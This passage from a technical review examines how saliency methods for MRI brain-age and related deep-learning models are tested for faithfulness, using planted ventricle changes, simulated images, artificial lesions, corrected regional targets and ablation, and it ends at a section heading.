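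The low scores for the tree models may partly come from the test. A decision tree's prediction changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so a small change often has no effect even if the feature matters. Ridge regression's perfect confirmation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because its results didn't vary between runs. The figures describe connections between regions, in models whose predictions correlated with age at only about 0.5, so they can't be applied to voxel maps from T1 scans.

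Applying both requirements improved the findings that Qiao and colleagues kept. Of the findings from single training runs, 11% were confirmed, with a faithfulness of 0.61. Combining several runs raised these figures to 45% and 0.77. Also filtering for reproducibility and faithfulness removed only three of the remaining 32 findings and raised the figures to 65% and 0.85.

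## Testing the map with age changes planted in the scans

A saliency map can depend on training and still mark the wrong tissue. Researchers can test for that error by creating a case in which they know the right answer. They alter one region in every training scan so that it changes with the person's age, train a network on the altered scans and compute maps for other people. If the network has learned to use the planted change, a faithful map should highlight the altered region, which serves as the ground-truth mask.

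The test also needs a second network, trained on the same people's original scans. Comparing the two networks' errors helps show whether the first one used the planted change. Comparing their maps shows how well a method scores when there is no planted change to find.

### Enlarging the ventricles in proportion to age

Guo and colleagues ran this test on brain age by enlarging the lateral ventricles in 3,027 scans of cognitively normal people aged 18 to 100. The scans came from the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center, an American research database. A program randomly selected a share of the white-matter voxels touching the ventricles and gave them the brightness of ventricular fluid. The share depended only on age. It was zero for the youngest 5% of people and 100% for the oldest 5%, and it rose linearly with age in between.

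Guo and colleagues trained one network on the altered scans and another, with the same architecture, on the originals. They then tested both on 370 cognitively normal people from ADNI, aged 55 to 89. The average error was 4.33 years for the network trained on altered scans and 4.87 years for the other.

The half-year improvement suggests that the first network did use the planted change, but it is small. For nine people in ten, the share of replaced voxels was an exact function of age, so a network that could measure that share perfectly would make almost no error for them. Measuring it is hard because ventricles naturally differ in size and the scan doesn't show which part the program added. The network therefore probably still took much of its information from natural signs of ageing. If so, saliency scores in the cortex or the cerebellum could be faithful even though they lie outside the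 mask, and a completely faithful map would not get full marks on this test.

### How the seven methods scored

The ground-truth map was the average difference between altered and original scans, which forms a band around the ventricles. Guo and colleagues took the absolute values of each saliency map, rescaled them and compared the result with the band using five measures:

- **Normalised mutual information (NMI)** measures how well the values in one image predict those in the other, from 1 (not at all) to 2 (perfectly).
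- **The Dice coefficient** is twice the overlap between two regions divided by their combined size.
- **Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS)** is the average score inside the band, after rescaling the map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
- **The correlation coefficient (CC)** is the ordinary correlation between the two maps.
- **Similarity (SIM)** takes the smaller of the two maps' values at each voxel and adds them up, so that identical maps score 1.

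The last three come from a benchmark for predicting where people look in a picture. The results for the network trained on altered scans are percentage differences from the masked gradient, which is the plain gradient with all scores outside the brain set to zero.

| Method | NMI | Dice | NSS | CC | SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | +0.04% | +0.4% | +87.7% | +87.1% | +78.0% |
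| Input times gradient | +0.02% | 0.0% | +49.3% | +56.4% | +39.6% |
| Masked gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient SHAP | −0.01% | −5.6% | −2.1% | −10.2% | +1.1% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.03% | −85.8% | −115.6% | −117.2% | −95.7% |
| Guided backpropagation | −0.03% | −94.3% | −157.2% | −163.1% | −95.0% |
| Plain gradient | −0.03% | −94.7% | −157.8% | −163.2% | −95.1% |

Integrated gradients ranked first on all five measures. NMI barely distinguishes the methods, and Dice separates the worst three from the rest but not the best three from one another. A fall of more than 100% means the score changed sign. If the masked gradient correlated positively with the band, the plain gradient correlated negatively, so its scores were lower around the ventricles than in the rest of the block.

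Percentage improvements don't show how good the best map was. An improvement of 87% would raise a correlation of 0.5 to 0.94, but one of 0.05 to only 0.09. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the masked gradient's correlation with the band was at most 0.53.

The shape of the mask may also have helped integrated gradients. The band lies around the ventricles, and with a reference of zero, integrated gradients and input times gradient tend to give higher scores to the bright tissue there than to the dark fluid inside. Scores inside the ventricles count as errors, although a network that measures ventricle size could respond to both the band and the fluid. This explanation is strongest if the band was still bright white matter in the 370 test scans. Guo and colleagues describe altering the training scans but don't say whether they altered the test scans too. If they did, many voxels in the band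 were dark, and the result for integrated gradients is more impressive.

### Why the network trained on original scans is the control

Ventricles have conspicuous edges, so a method that favours such edges would score well on this test with any network. The control network can reveal this bias because it was never trained on altered scans. Guo and colleagues scored its maps against the same band.

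For the masked gradient, the correlation with the band was 328% higher in the network trained on altered scans than in the control, and NSS was 294% higher. The control network's map therefore scored about a quarter as high without any planted change. The difference between the two networks is the best evidence in the study that a map can reflect what a network has learned. Guo and colleagues report that scores also rose for the other methods.

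The ranking of the methods is less well supported, because integrated gradients was also the best at locating the planted enlargement in the control network, which had never learned it. Ventricles also grow naturally with age, so the control network may have relied on them and integrated gradients may have shown this well. Alternatively, the method may favour the borders of ventricles in any scan. Scoring an untrained network or an edge filter against the same band would help to distinguish these explanations.

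Ranking methods by how much their score rises from the control network to the network trained on altered scans would be fairer than ranking them by final score. Suppose method A's maps correlate with the band at 0.5 in the control network and 0.6 in the other, while method B's go from 0.1 to 0.4. Method A has the higher final score, but the planted change raised method B's score three times as much.

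### Are scores outside the brain a mistake?

The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM ranked last because they put most of their saliency outside the brain, which the study's preprint calls "undesirable". For the plain gradient, at least, this isn't necessarily an error. Its map is identical to the masked gradient's inside the brain, so the whole difference between their results comes from the background.

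A linear model shows how a network can become sensitive to empty space:

predicted age = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ

Each training step changes the weight wᵢ in proportion to the prediction error multiplied by the voxel's brightness xᵢ. If a background voxel is zero in every scan, its weight keeps its random starting value. The gradient at that voxel equals this weight, so it correctly measures the model's sensitivity to the voxel but has nothing to do with ageing. Convolutional filters are less prone to this problem because they use the same weights at every position. However, Guo and colleagues' network ends in layers with separate weights for different positions, where something similar could happen.

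Some of the sensitivity outside the brain may be learned. Guo and colleagues speculate that the shape of the brain's boundary changes with age and that the network uses it. Their maps give this some support. In the network trained on 10,716 scans from three sources, the outside scores were diffuse, as one would expect from leftover weights. In the control network, they lay in a narrow band along the brain's surface, as one would expect if the network used the brain's outline. The two networks had the same architecture, so the difference must come from training, including its random start.

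This defence doesn't cover guided backpropagation or guided Grad-CAM, because neither measures plain sensitivity. Still, their low rank doesn't show how well they perform inside the brain, because Guo and colleagues didn't mask either one. The tests with random weights are a better reason to distrust both methods.

An unmasked gradient map can therefore show accurately where the model's prediction is sensitive to the input and still be useless as a guide to anatomy. Even inside the brain, a high gradient does not mean that the tissue has aged. *Deep learning‐based MRI analysis reveals Lewy body co‐pathology accelerates brain aging* compares gradient maps between groups of patients, but for this reason treats the maps as a source of hypotheses rather than direct evidence of tissue loss.

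### Simulated brains and the sign of relevance

Guo and colleagues dropped the signs of the scores, so their test can't show whether a method correctly separates evidence for an older brain from evidence for a younger one. In *Towards the Interpretability of Deep Learning Models for Multi-modal Neuroimaging*, Hofmann, Beyer and colleagues (2022) examined this for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with much simpler images. They drew 2,000 flat rings on a black background and gave each an age between 20 and 80. Older rings were missing more material at the inner and outer edges, to imitate enlarged ventricles and a shrinking cortex. From age 40, the rings also gained bright spots that represented lesions. Random variation made each change an imperfect guide to age.

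A two-dimensional version of their brain-age network predicted the rings' ages with an average error of 2.80 years. The LRP maps highlighted both edges and the lesions. Damaged areas mostly had positive relevance and intact areas mostly negative relevance, often within the same ring.

The signs have this meaning because of a choice made before training. The last layer of a network adds a constant, called the bias, to its weighted inputs. Hofmann and colleagues started the bias at the average age of the rings, 51.1 years, so the rest of the network only had to learn deviations from the average. Hofmann and colleagues express the result as

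predicted age = 51.1 + sum of all relevance

A ring with a predicted age of 63 therefore has a total relevance of +11.9, and one with a predicted age of 41 has −10.1. If the bias had started at zero, the other inputs would have had to account for most of the predicted age, and even a young ring would probably have had a positive total.

Taylor and colleagues cite this simulation as their reason for analysing only positive relevance when looking for regions that make a brain appear older. That reasoning applies only if the network's output has a reference comparable to the simulation's.

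The signs were less reliable for single pixels. Relevance tended to have one sign across a whole patch, so a few pixels had the wrong sign for their condition. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the network combines evidence from neighbouring damage. The LRP rule may also contribute, because with α = 1 in the convolutional layers, the final layers set the sign, and one feature there can cover a large patch of the image.

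The simulation is a fairly weak test of faithfulness. Hofmann and colleagues judged the maps by eye, tried only one method and had no control network. The rings contain no folds or other anatomy that could produce false scores. All the planted changes increase with age, so the study did not systematically test conflicting evidence, such as a ring with an old inner edge and a young outer one. Planting such conflicts would test the maps' signs more strictly.

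Hofmann and colleagues also applied the method to real brains. They point out that high scores around a ventricle could mean the network is responding to the ventricle's size, changes in the adjoining tissue or both. This ambiguity also affects Guo and colleagues' test.

### Planted lesions and the effect of the background

In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) planted lesions instead of gradual changes. They trained networks to tell images with two small round lesions from images with none. One set of 60,000 images used real MRI slices as the background, and another used the same lesions on Perlin noise, a smooth random texture. The networks averaged 94% accuracy on the MRI slices and 98% on the noise.

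Budding and colleagues scored eight saliency methods on 200 images with lesions. Each image had two lesions, each 10 pixels across, which together covered about 160 of its 26,880 pixels, or 0.6%. With lesions this small, the area under the ROC curve, a popular measure, is misleading. It is the chance that a random lesion pixel outranks a random background pixel. Even at a value of 0.9, about 2,700 background pixels outrank the average lesion pixel. Budding and colleagues found that nearly all the methods scored fairly high on this measure, even when their maps looked poor. They put more trust in two measures of precision, which reflect how many of the highest-scoring pixels belong to a lesion.

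On those measures, the plain gradient did relatively well with both backgrounds. LRP with the zero rule did well on MRI slices but less well on noise, while PatternNet, a method that tries to separate signal from noise in each layer, did better on noise. The maps from guided backpropagation, deconvolution and PatternNet mostly reproduced the background. The ranking therefore changed with the background, although the lesions and the network design stayed the same.

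LRP maps of real brains may also simply redraw the scan. To address this concern, Taylor and colleagues tested whether their maps differed from the scans, and found significant differences almost everywhere in the brain. That test is too easy to pass, because an edge filter's output also differs from the scan, even though it depends only on the scan.

Budding and colleagues also found that in images without lesions, the plain gradient, LRP with the zero rule and PatternAttribution (a relative of PatternNet) highlighted spots that looked like lesions, mostly on MRI slices. A reader would mistake these for real lesions. The gradient's spots may again be correct as a measure of sensitivity, because a small change in brightness there could move the network towards reporting a lesion. The precision scores don't reflect this problem, because Budding and colleagues could compute them only for images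 that contained lesions.

The plain gradient did well in this experiment but came last in Guo and colleagues' test. The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. Budding and colleagues trained on 42,000 two-dimensional images, using a classification task and small local targets. Neither ranking will necessarily hold for another network.

Oliveira and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, also planted artificial lesions in MRI slices, and included the edge-filter and untrained-network controls that Budding and colleagues lacked. The saliency methods' scores differed widely, even for the same network and correctly classified images. The scores also depended strongly on the pre-training task and the number of pre-trained layers. A good score therefore applies to the combination of a method and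 a particular network.

### Does planting a change alter the task?

Siegel and colleagues, whose own tests use unaltered scans, object that existing tests of saliency methods in brain imaging are too small or modify the images unrealistically, citing the studies by Budding, Hofmann and Oliveira as examples. A network trained on altered scans may learn to detect the alteration instead of learning how brains age. A saliency map may also easily highlight an artificial change but miss the faint, widespread changes of real ageing.

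Guo and colleagues simulated ventricle widening by replacing random voxels along the ventricle's wall. This leaves a speckled rim, whereas a real ventricle widens smoothly. The network could use the amount of speckle to predict age without measuring the ventricle.

There is also some evidence that results on artificial data don't transfer to real scans. McClure compared models that decode functional MRI, which records brain activity. Some linear models gave good saliency maps on synthetic data, but nonlinear networks gave better ones on real scans. The study compared models rather than saliency methods, but it still gives a reason not to choose a tool on synthetic results alone.

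A faithful map should show whatever the network uses, even if it is artificial. If the network relies on speckle at the ventricle wall, the map should highlight that wall. If the network used a strong change in a known place and the method misses it, there is little reason to trust the method with subtler changes. Failing this test is therefore more informative than passing it. A method that passes can find a sharp, local signal, but that is little evidence that it can find thinning spread over the whole cortex.

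Planting the changes more carefully would answer part of the objection. Warping the scan to widen the ventricles smoothly would remove the speckle. Researchers could also enlarge the ventricles by a random amount, unrelated to age, and train the network to predict that amount. Natural signs of ageing would then no longer directly reveal the correct prediction.

Even then, some scores outside the band could be faithful. To estimate how much of a ventricle is artificial, the network has to estimate its original size, and the size of the head or third ventricle could help with that. These features would act as suppressor variables, and comparing the map with the mask would count their scores as errors.

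## Testing the map on brain measurements of known location

Instead of altering the scans, researchers can alter what the network has to predict. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel and colleagues trained networks on about 45,000 UK Biobank scans to predict measurements that depend, as far as possible, on one part of the brain. A faithful map should then highlight that part. They used three kinds of target: measurements of a single region, artificial diseases that involve two regions, and the volume of a person's white-matter lesions. (They also compared brain-age maps with the literature on ageing, but that tests plausibility.)

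### Turning a measurement into a target with a known location

Siegel and colleagues chose ten of the many automatically extracted measurements that UK Biobank provides for each scan. Two are the average brightness of the pallidum and the putamen, clusters of grey matter deep in the brain. Four are volumes, of the hippocampus, caudate nucleus, lateral ventricle and brain stem. The other four describe patches of cortex: the thickness of the postcentral gyrus and the short insular gyrus, and the surface area of the gyrus rectus and the orbital gyrus. Every measurement except brain stem volume comes from one hemisphere only.

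The raw measurements are unsuitable because a network can estimate one structure from others, such as the hippocampus from the ventricles. The team therefore removed the variation that each target shares with the rest of the brain:

1. They collected other measurements, 99 for targets below the cortex and 444 for cortical targets. They left out every measurement of the target structure, in both hemispheres, so that the correction wouldn't remove the signal itself.
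2. They ran a principal component analysis, which replaces the measurements with weighted sums of them, called components, that are uncorrelated with one another. The first component captures as much of the variation between people as possible, the second as much as possible of the remainder, and so on. The early components mostly reflect influences on the whole brain, such as head size and general shrinkage.
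3. They used linear regression to predict the target from the first k components and kept only what the regression could not predict.
4. They chose k by eye. For different values of k, they correlated the corrected measurement with the brightness of every voxel across 5,000 people and picked the value that best confined the correlations to the target region.

In symbols, with c₁ to cₖ as the components,

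corrected value = measured value − (b₀ + b₁c₁ + … + bₖcₖ)

Suppose one person's hippocampus measures 4.0 ml, but the expected volume given the rest of the brain is 4.2 ml. Another person's measures 3.8 ml, and the expected volume is 3.5 ml. The corrected values are −0.2 ml and +0.3 ml, so the second person has the higher corrected value despite the smaller hippocampus.

For the brightness of the pallidum, the correlations covered much of the brain before correction. Removing three components narrowed them, and removing 15 confined them to the pallidum. The final values of k are less clear, because the text and results table of the companion manuscript, which describes the correction, disagree on some of them. The text gives 20 to 75 components for brightness and 15 to 55 for volumes, but the table lists 175 for the pallidum, 120 for the putamen, 145 for the hippocampus and 125 for the caudate.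 These four numbers can't be right if the analysis started from 99 measurements, because it can't yield more components than measurements. The text and table agree on the numbers for the cortical targets, which range from 100 to 425.

### Masking the region and retraining

To confirm the location of the signal, the team set the target region to zero in every scan, trained a new network on the masked scans and tested it on other masked scans. If the corrected measurement could be predicted from the rest of the brain, the new network could learn to do so. As a simpler check, the table also gives the share of significantly correlated voxels that lay inside the region's mask before and after correction.

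| Target | R², raw | R², corrected | R², corrected and masked | Correlated voxels inside the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 15% → 100% |
| Putamen, brightness | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 16% → 97% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 11% → 90% |
| Caudate, volume | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 14% → 99% |
| Lateral ventricle, volume | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 42% → 97% |
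| Brain stem, volume | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 10% → 45% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 8% → 60% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 7% → 52% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 6% → 97% |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 13% → 96% |

After masking, nine of the ten targets could barely be predicted. The exception was the brain stem, with an R² of 0.31, which Siegel and colleagues attribute to its extensive connections and its large, well-defined shape. The brain stem was also corrected least, with only 15 components removed, and more than half of its correlated voxels still lay outside the mask. A map for the brain stem could therefore correctly highlight other tissue.

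The team widened each mask before applying it, because the edge of a structure carries information about its size. The margin is 20 mm in the text of the companion manuscript but 2 mm in the appendix. A sphere of 1.8 ml, roughly the size of one pallidum, grows to 3.6 ml with a 2 mm margin and to about 88 ml with a 20 mm margin. The wider mask would also remove most of the neighbouring structures, so an R² of zero would show only that the signal lies within 2 cm of the pallidum. That is too imprecise to justify a score that counts everything more than 2 mm from the region as an error.

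The companion manuscript also describes an 18-layer ResNet, while the networks explained in the main paper have 50 layers, and one of the manuscript's figures carries a note that all the numbers are placeholders. The overall result of the masking experiment is too clear-cut for such slips to explain it, but repeating the experiment will require the code or the team's help.

### Artificial diseases and lesion load

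Diseases often affect several regions at once. To imitate this, the team combined pairs of corrected measurements into two artificial diseases. A person has the first if their gyrus rectus has a large area (above the 60th percentile) and their caudate has a small volume (at or below the 40th). The second combines a thick postcentral gyrus with a small hippocampus. The team dropped everyone who fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles on either measurement, which left about 29,000 people per disease. A quarter of them had the artificial disease, as expected if the two corrected measurements were unrelated.

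The networks classified 83% and 80% of people correctly. Calling everyone healthy would have been right 75% of the time, so the networks had only partly learned to recognize the diseases.

The ground-truth mask for each disease combines its two regions, so the test is easier than it sounds and can't show whether a map weights the regions correctly. For example, a map that highlights only the caudate can get a perfect score even when the diagnosis also depends on the gyrus rectus. The network may even have relied mainly on the caudate, since the caudate's corrected volume is much easier to predict (R² of 0.88, against 0.41 for the gyrus rectus).

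The lesion task is closer to clinical work. White-matter lesions appear as bright spots on FLAIR, another type of MRI scan, and their number and position differ from person to person. The network predicted their total volume, and a program called BIANCA outlined them in each scan to make an individual mask for each person. The team didn't correct lesion volume for variation shared with the rest of the brain. Older people tend to have both more lesions and larger ventricles, so a network could base part of its estimate on the ventricles. The R² of 0.93 is too high for the ventricles to be the main basis of the estimate, but saliency scores outside the lesions aren't necessarily errors.

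### How the maps were scored

The three measures of map quality answer different questions. Relevance mass accuracy (RMA) is the share of the total score that falls inside the mask:

RMA = sum of absolute scores inside the mask / sum of absolute scores everywhere

For the regional targets, the team fitted the mask to each person's anatomy and widened it by 2 mm. They left the lesion masks as they were.

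The true-positive rate is the share of people for whom the target region ranked among the map's top three. The team ranked regions by the 99th percentile of the scores within each one. They accepted any of the top three places because a small neighbouring region, such as the groove beside a gyrus, can carry information about the target's border. With 100 to 200 regions, random maps would place the target in the top three in about 2% or 3% of people.

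The false-positive rate is the share of people whose map has a strong score far from the target region. A map counts as a false positive if any score more than 2 cm from the region exceeds the 99th percentile of the scores within 2 cm of it. That score can still be lower than the peak in the region. A rate of 0.9 means that 90% of people have a map with at least one such score, not that 90% of each map is wrong.

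All three measures use absolute scores, so none of them tests whether a method gets the direction of an effect right.

### Results by target

The table gives the true-positive rates of SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM and the false-positive rates of SmoothGrad and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The LRP column covers four combinations of rules. The team left the brain stem and the ventricle out of these comparisons.

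| Target | Found by SmoothGrad | Found by Grad-CAM, last layer | False positives, SmoothGrad | False positives, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.11–0.45 |
| Putamen, brightness | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.26–0.48 |
| Caudate, volume | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.29–0.59 |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.41–0.72 |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.86–0.99 |
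| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.63–0.86 |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.23–0.35 |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.08–0.22 |

SmoothGrad found the region in nearly everyone, even for the thickness of the short insular gyrus, which the network predicted poorly. Its one notable weakness was the postcentral gyrus, where about one map in five had a strong spot far from the target.

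Grad-CAM's results vary too much to be useful. It found the caudate in 84% of people and the putamen in none. Its cells are coarse, so the interpolated peak can land on a neighbouring structure, which could explain the variation. But finer grids from earlier layers didn't solve the problem. With maps from one stage earlier, the success rate rose from 6% to 65% for the hippocampus but fell from 84% to 8% for the caudate. Maps from the earliest stage found the region in 1% to 5% of people, about as often as random maps would.

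Grad-CAM's final ReLU may have contributed. Corrected measurements average zero, so many people have negative values, and the ReLU could remove the target region from their maps.

The LRP maps often highlighted large areas in both hemispheres, well beyond the target. LRP did disproportionately well on large, high-contrast structures such as the lateral ventricles, though those maps also contained artefacts.

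For lesion load, SmoothGrad again located the target best, but its maps for individual people were less sharp than those for the simpler targets. The team smoothed all maps with a 4 mm filter, which alone would blur the outline of a small lesion.

Siegel and colleagues also report that SmoothGrad's average RMA was significantly higher than that of every LRP and Grad-CAM variant (p < 0.00001). With thousands of test scans, however, even small differences become significant, and the comparison accounts for variation between people but not between training runs. Their main figure also rescales RMA so that the best method in each row gets 1 and the worst gets 0, which would make scores of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.46 look as far apart as 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10. The consistency across eight targets is better evidence, as is the similar pattern they found when they repeated the main analyses with another convolutional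 network, DenseNet-121.

### The reversed ranking on photographs

LRP and Grad-CAM became popular because they work well on photographs. To check their implementations, Siegel and colleagues ran the same methods on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. They used a two-dimensional ResNet-50 and 7,769 pictures in which the labelled object had an outline and filled no more than half the image. The ranking reversed, with LRP and Grad-CAM achieving high RMA and SmoothGrad doing comparatively poorly.

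This makes a programming error an unlikely explanation for the poor results on brain scans. The team suggests that the results stem from differences between photographs and brain scans. Photographs contain objects with sharp edges, and researchers chose LRP's usual combinations of rules partly because the resulting maps outlined such objects clearly. Many brain structures have no sharp edge. The border of a subcortical nucleus, for instance, is a gradual change in brightness, so a rule that favours edges may assign the scores to the nearest strong contrast instead.

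The experiment doesn't show that the kind of image caused the reversal, because the task and the treatment of negative scores also differed. The ImageNet network classified pictures, while most of the brain networks predicted a continuous value. The team discarded negative scores for photographs but took absolute values for brain scans. Regression alone can't explain the reversal, because LRP and Grad-CAM also performed poorly on the artificial diseases, which were classification tasks.

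The ground truth for photographs is also weaker. An outline of a boat shows where the boat is, but the network may have recognised it partly by the water. A faithful map would then highlight the water and score lower for it. Nobody masked the objects and retrained the network to check this, so SmoothGrad's lower score on ImageNet may not reflect lower faithfulness.

### Are scores outside the target always wrong?

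The network can't estimate the corrected volume of the hippocampus from the hippocampus alone. In the example with a measured volume of 3.8 ml and an expected volume of 3.5 ml, it has to estimate both numbers, and the expected volume depends on the rest of the brain. Tissue outside the hippocampus acts as a suppressor variable, because it helps the network remove the effects of head size and general shrinkage from the hippocampal volume. A map that highlights this tissue is faithful, but it gets a lower score on the test.

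The masking experiment can't rule this out. Once the hippocampus is masked, the suppressors have nothing left to correct, so R² falls to zero whether or not the original network used them. Masking everything except the hippocampus and retraining would be more informative. If R² stayed at 0.72, the network wouldn't need the rest of the brain. If it fell, the size of the drop would show how much the rest had helped.

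Siegel and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that suppressors are a plausible source of relevance outside the mask. They still penalise this relevance, because they consider suppressors "a rather technical insight of model behavior" and think biomedical maps should prioritise regions directly related to the target. This is a defensible view of what a map is for, and close to the requirement of Wilming and colleagues that important features be associated with the target, but applying it doesn't test faithfulness. The main text also treats any attribution outside the target as a failure of the method, which is a stronger claim than the supplement supports.

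Suppressors probably don't explain most of LRP's false positives. Input times gradient and DeepLift measure contributions, as LRP does, and Siegel and colleagues found both reliable on the same networks. If those networks had relied heavily on some distant region, these two methods should have highlighted it too. Plain gradients also marked suppressors in tests by Wilming and colleagues, yet SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, rarely gave strong scores far from the target. This second argument is weaker because the team removed all scores below the 99th percentile, which could have hidden suppression spread thinly over the whole brain.

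Imperfect correction may account for some of the false positives. Among the eight targets, the thickness of the short insular gyrus, the thickness of the postcentral gyrus and the volume of the hippocampus had the smallest shares of correlated voxels inside the mask (52%, 60% and 90%) and the three highest false-positive rates for LRP. Thin or intricate structures may be hard for both the correction and the method, but the pattern is a reason to put more weight on targets such as the caudate, where 99% of the correlated voxels lay inside the mask. LRP still had false positives for the caudate in 29% to 59% of people.

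The correction for the left hippocampus did not include measurements of the right one, so the corrected value may still vary with the size of the right hippocampus. If it does, saliency scores in the right hippocampus would reflect real information. The masked network's R² of 0.04 suggests that little such information remained, provided that the mask covered only the left side.

### Why SmoothGrad succeeded where the plain gradient failed

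SmoothGrad averages plain gradients, and the plain gradient came last in the planted-ventricle test by Guo and colleagues. The two results are compatible, because the plain gradient did far better in that test once the researchers removed its scores outside the brain.

The two studies also processed their maps differently. Guo and colleagues only rescaled their maps, whereas Siegel and colleagues smoothed theirs and removed values below the 99th percentile. Suppose a map gives 10 points to each of the 4,000 voxels in the target region and 0.1 to each of the other 4.9 million in the block. The target gets 40,000 points and the rest about 490,000, so the RMA is only 8%. If a 99th-percentile cut-off keeps only the top 49,000 voxels, the rest contributes 4,500 points and the RMA rises to 90%. Without the cut-off, low values spread across the whole scan therefore greatly reduce the RMA.

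The networks were also trained on different amounts of data. Siegel and colleagues used more than 36,000 scans per regional target, and Guo and colleagues used about 2,400 for the planted-ventricle test. With fewer training scans, Guo and colleagues' network may have kept more random sensitivity to the background. It could also use natural signs of ageing outside the mask, whereas Siegel and colleagues' corrected measurements left much less information outside the target region.

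Adding noise and averaging may also have helped, but neither study shows by how much, because Guo and colleagues didn't test SmoothGrad and Siegel and colleagues didn't test the plain gradient. If the plain gradient does just as well after smoothing and a cut-off, SmoothGrad's 20 noisy copies are unnecessary. Only input times gradient did well in both studies.

SmoothGrad's main assumption is that small random changes to a scan reveal how the network behaves on similar scans. Siegel and colleagues find this easier to defend than any choice of baseline, but they don't claim that SmoothGrad is clearly more accurate than input times gradient or DeepLift.

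Tests on regional targets also can't establish whether SmoothGrad is suitable for comparing regions. When nearly all the information comes from one structure, sensitivity and contribution are both highest there. Brain-age predictions draw on many structures, and a sensitivity map can mark all of them but still misrank their contributions, as in the earlier example with two volumes. The tests are therefore good evidence that SmoothGrad finds the right place, but much weaker evidence that its brightest region contributed most to a predicted age.

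### The case for LRP

Siegel and colleagues don't reject LRP as such. Input times gradient, which is equivalent to LRP with its simplest rule, did well on brain scans, so the problem seems to lie in the more elaborate rules, which the team used with the default settings of the Zennit software. Zennit comes from researchers close to LRP's inventors, and the team thanks two leading LRP researchers, Grégoire Montavon and Wojciech Samek, for discussing the implementation. The tests are thus a fair assessment of LRP as most people use it, but not of what it could achieve with rules designed for brain scans.

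In their results, using the flat rule at the first layer, as two of the four variants did, lowered the false-positive rate for all eight targets. The average fell from 0.54 to 0.36 with the alpha-beta rule in the middle layers and from 0.56 to 0.42 with the z-plus rule, still above SmoothGrad's average of 0.04.

The flat rule ignores brightness at the first layer, so the improvement fits one of the team's proposed explanations, that extreme brightness values inflate the scores. It also fits a more mundane explanation, that the flat rule smooths the map by spreading relevance evenly over neighbouring voxels, which lowers isolated peaks. Testing the original variants with a wider smoothing filter would help to separate the two explanations.

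Work outside brain imaging supports adapting the rules. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares methods after tuning their settings. A version of LRP built around the gamma rule, which strengthens positive inputs without discarding negative ones, scored 0.71 on a measure of localisation. LRP with the epsilon rule scored 0.60 to 0.64, SmoothGrad 0.55 and the plain gradient 0.48. The gamma version also did better than SmoothGrad on measures of faithfulness. The best value of gamma was 2 for localisation but 0.5 for faithfulness, so the setting that puts the scores in the expected place isn't necessarily the one that best describes the network.

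*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of the mathematics behind such methods, describes combinations of rules as more faithful in practice than any single rule. The brain results contradict this, since the simplest rule did better than the combinations. The review also warns that some rules can give relevance to an input that the model ignores. The flat rule, for example, gives every voxel under a filter the same share of relevance, including voxels where the filter's weight is zero.

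Averaging LRP maps over noisy copies of the scan, as SmoothGrad does with gradients, might also help. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) notes that researchers have already tried this. Siegel and colleagues averaged over noisy copies for SmoothGrad but not for LRP, so part of SmoothGrad's advantage could come from the averaging. Averaging would probably not remove a bias towards strong edges, because an edge stays in the same place in every copy.

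Clark and colleagues give a reason to doubt that LRP's reputation on photographs is fully deserved. A well-known demonstration from 2019 used LRP to expose a network that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. Their own watermark experiment, in which LRP highlighted the watermark whatever its role in training, used the same settings. In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell animals from vehicles and made some of the pictures darker or brighter. Both LRP variants gave more importance to lightness in brighter pictures, whether or not lightness had been a clue in training. Integrated gradients and gradient SHAP did the same, so this fault isn't peculiar to LRP. (Stefan Haufe is an author of both this study and the one on brain scans, so the two aren't entirely independent.)

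The most relevant finding for brain age is that LRP tends to highlight the ventricles and the brain stem even when the target lies elsewhere. In Taylor and colleagues' brain-age maps, LRP marked the ventricles and DeepLift marked the tissue around them. The tests on corrected measurements make it more likely that part of this difference comes from LRP itself. An LRP map made with the usual rules is therefore poor evidence that the brain-age network used the ventricles, although the tests don't show that it ignored them.

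Higgs and colleagues recommend justifying the choice of rule for each layer, but for brain scans there is still little to base that choice on. Siegel and colleagues call LRP provisional until someone develops suitable rules, and they moved their own analysis of its settings to a separate manuscript. As of December 2026, neither that manuscript nor a published reply from LRP's developers appears to be available, and the study seems to exist only in its original August 2025 version. The University of Tübingen's project *Validating Explainable AI in Clinical Neuroimaging* (January 2026 to December 2028) is intended to extend this kind of test to more network architectures and to produce open benchmarks and guidelines.

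## Removing regions and measuring the change in predicted age

Planting changes in the scans or altering the target requires training a new network for the test. Ablation works on the brain-age network that a study actually used. The researcher replaces part of a scan, runs the scan through the network again and records the difference:

effect of region G = f(x) − f(x with G replaced)

Ablation, or removing a region and measuring the change in predicted age, is the most direct test of whether a highlighted region influenced a prediction, because it gives the effect in years and requires no assumption about where the signal lies. But the result also depends on what replaces the region and how much of the same information remains elsewhere in the brain.

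### Occluding one region at a time

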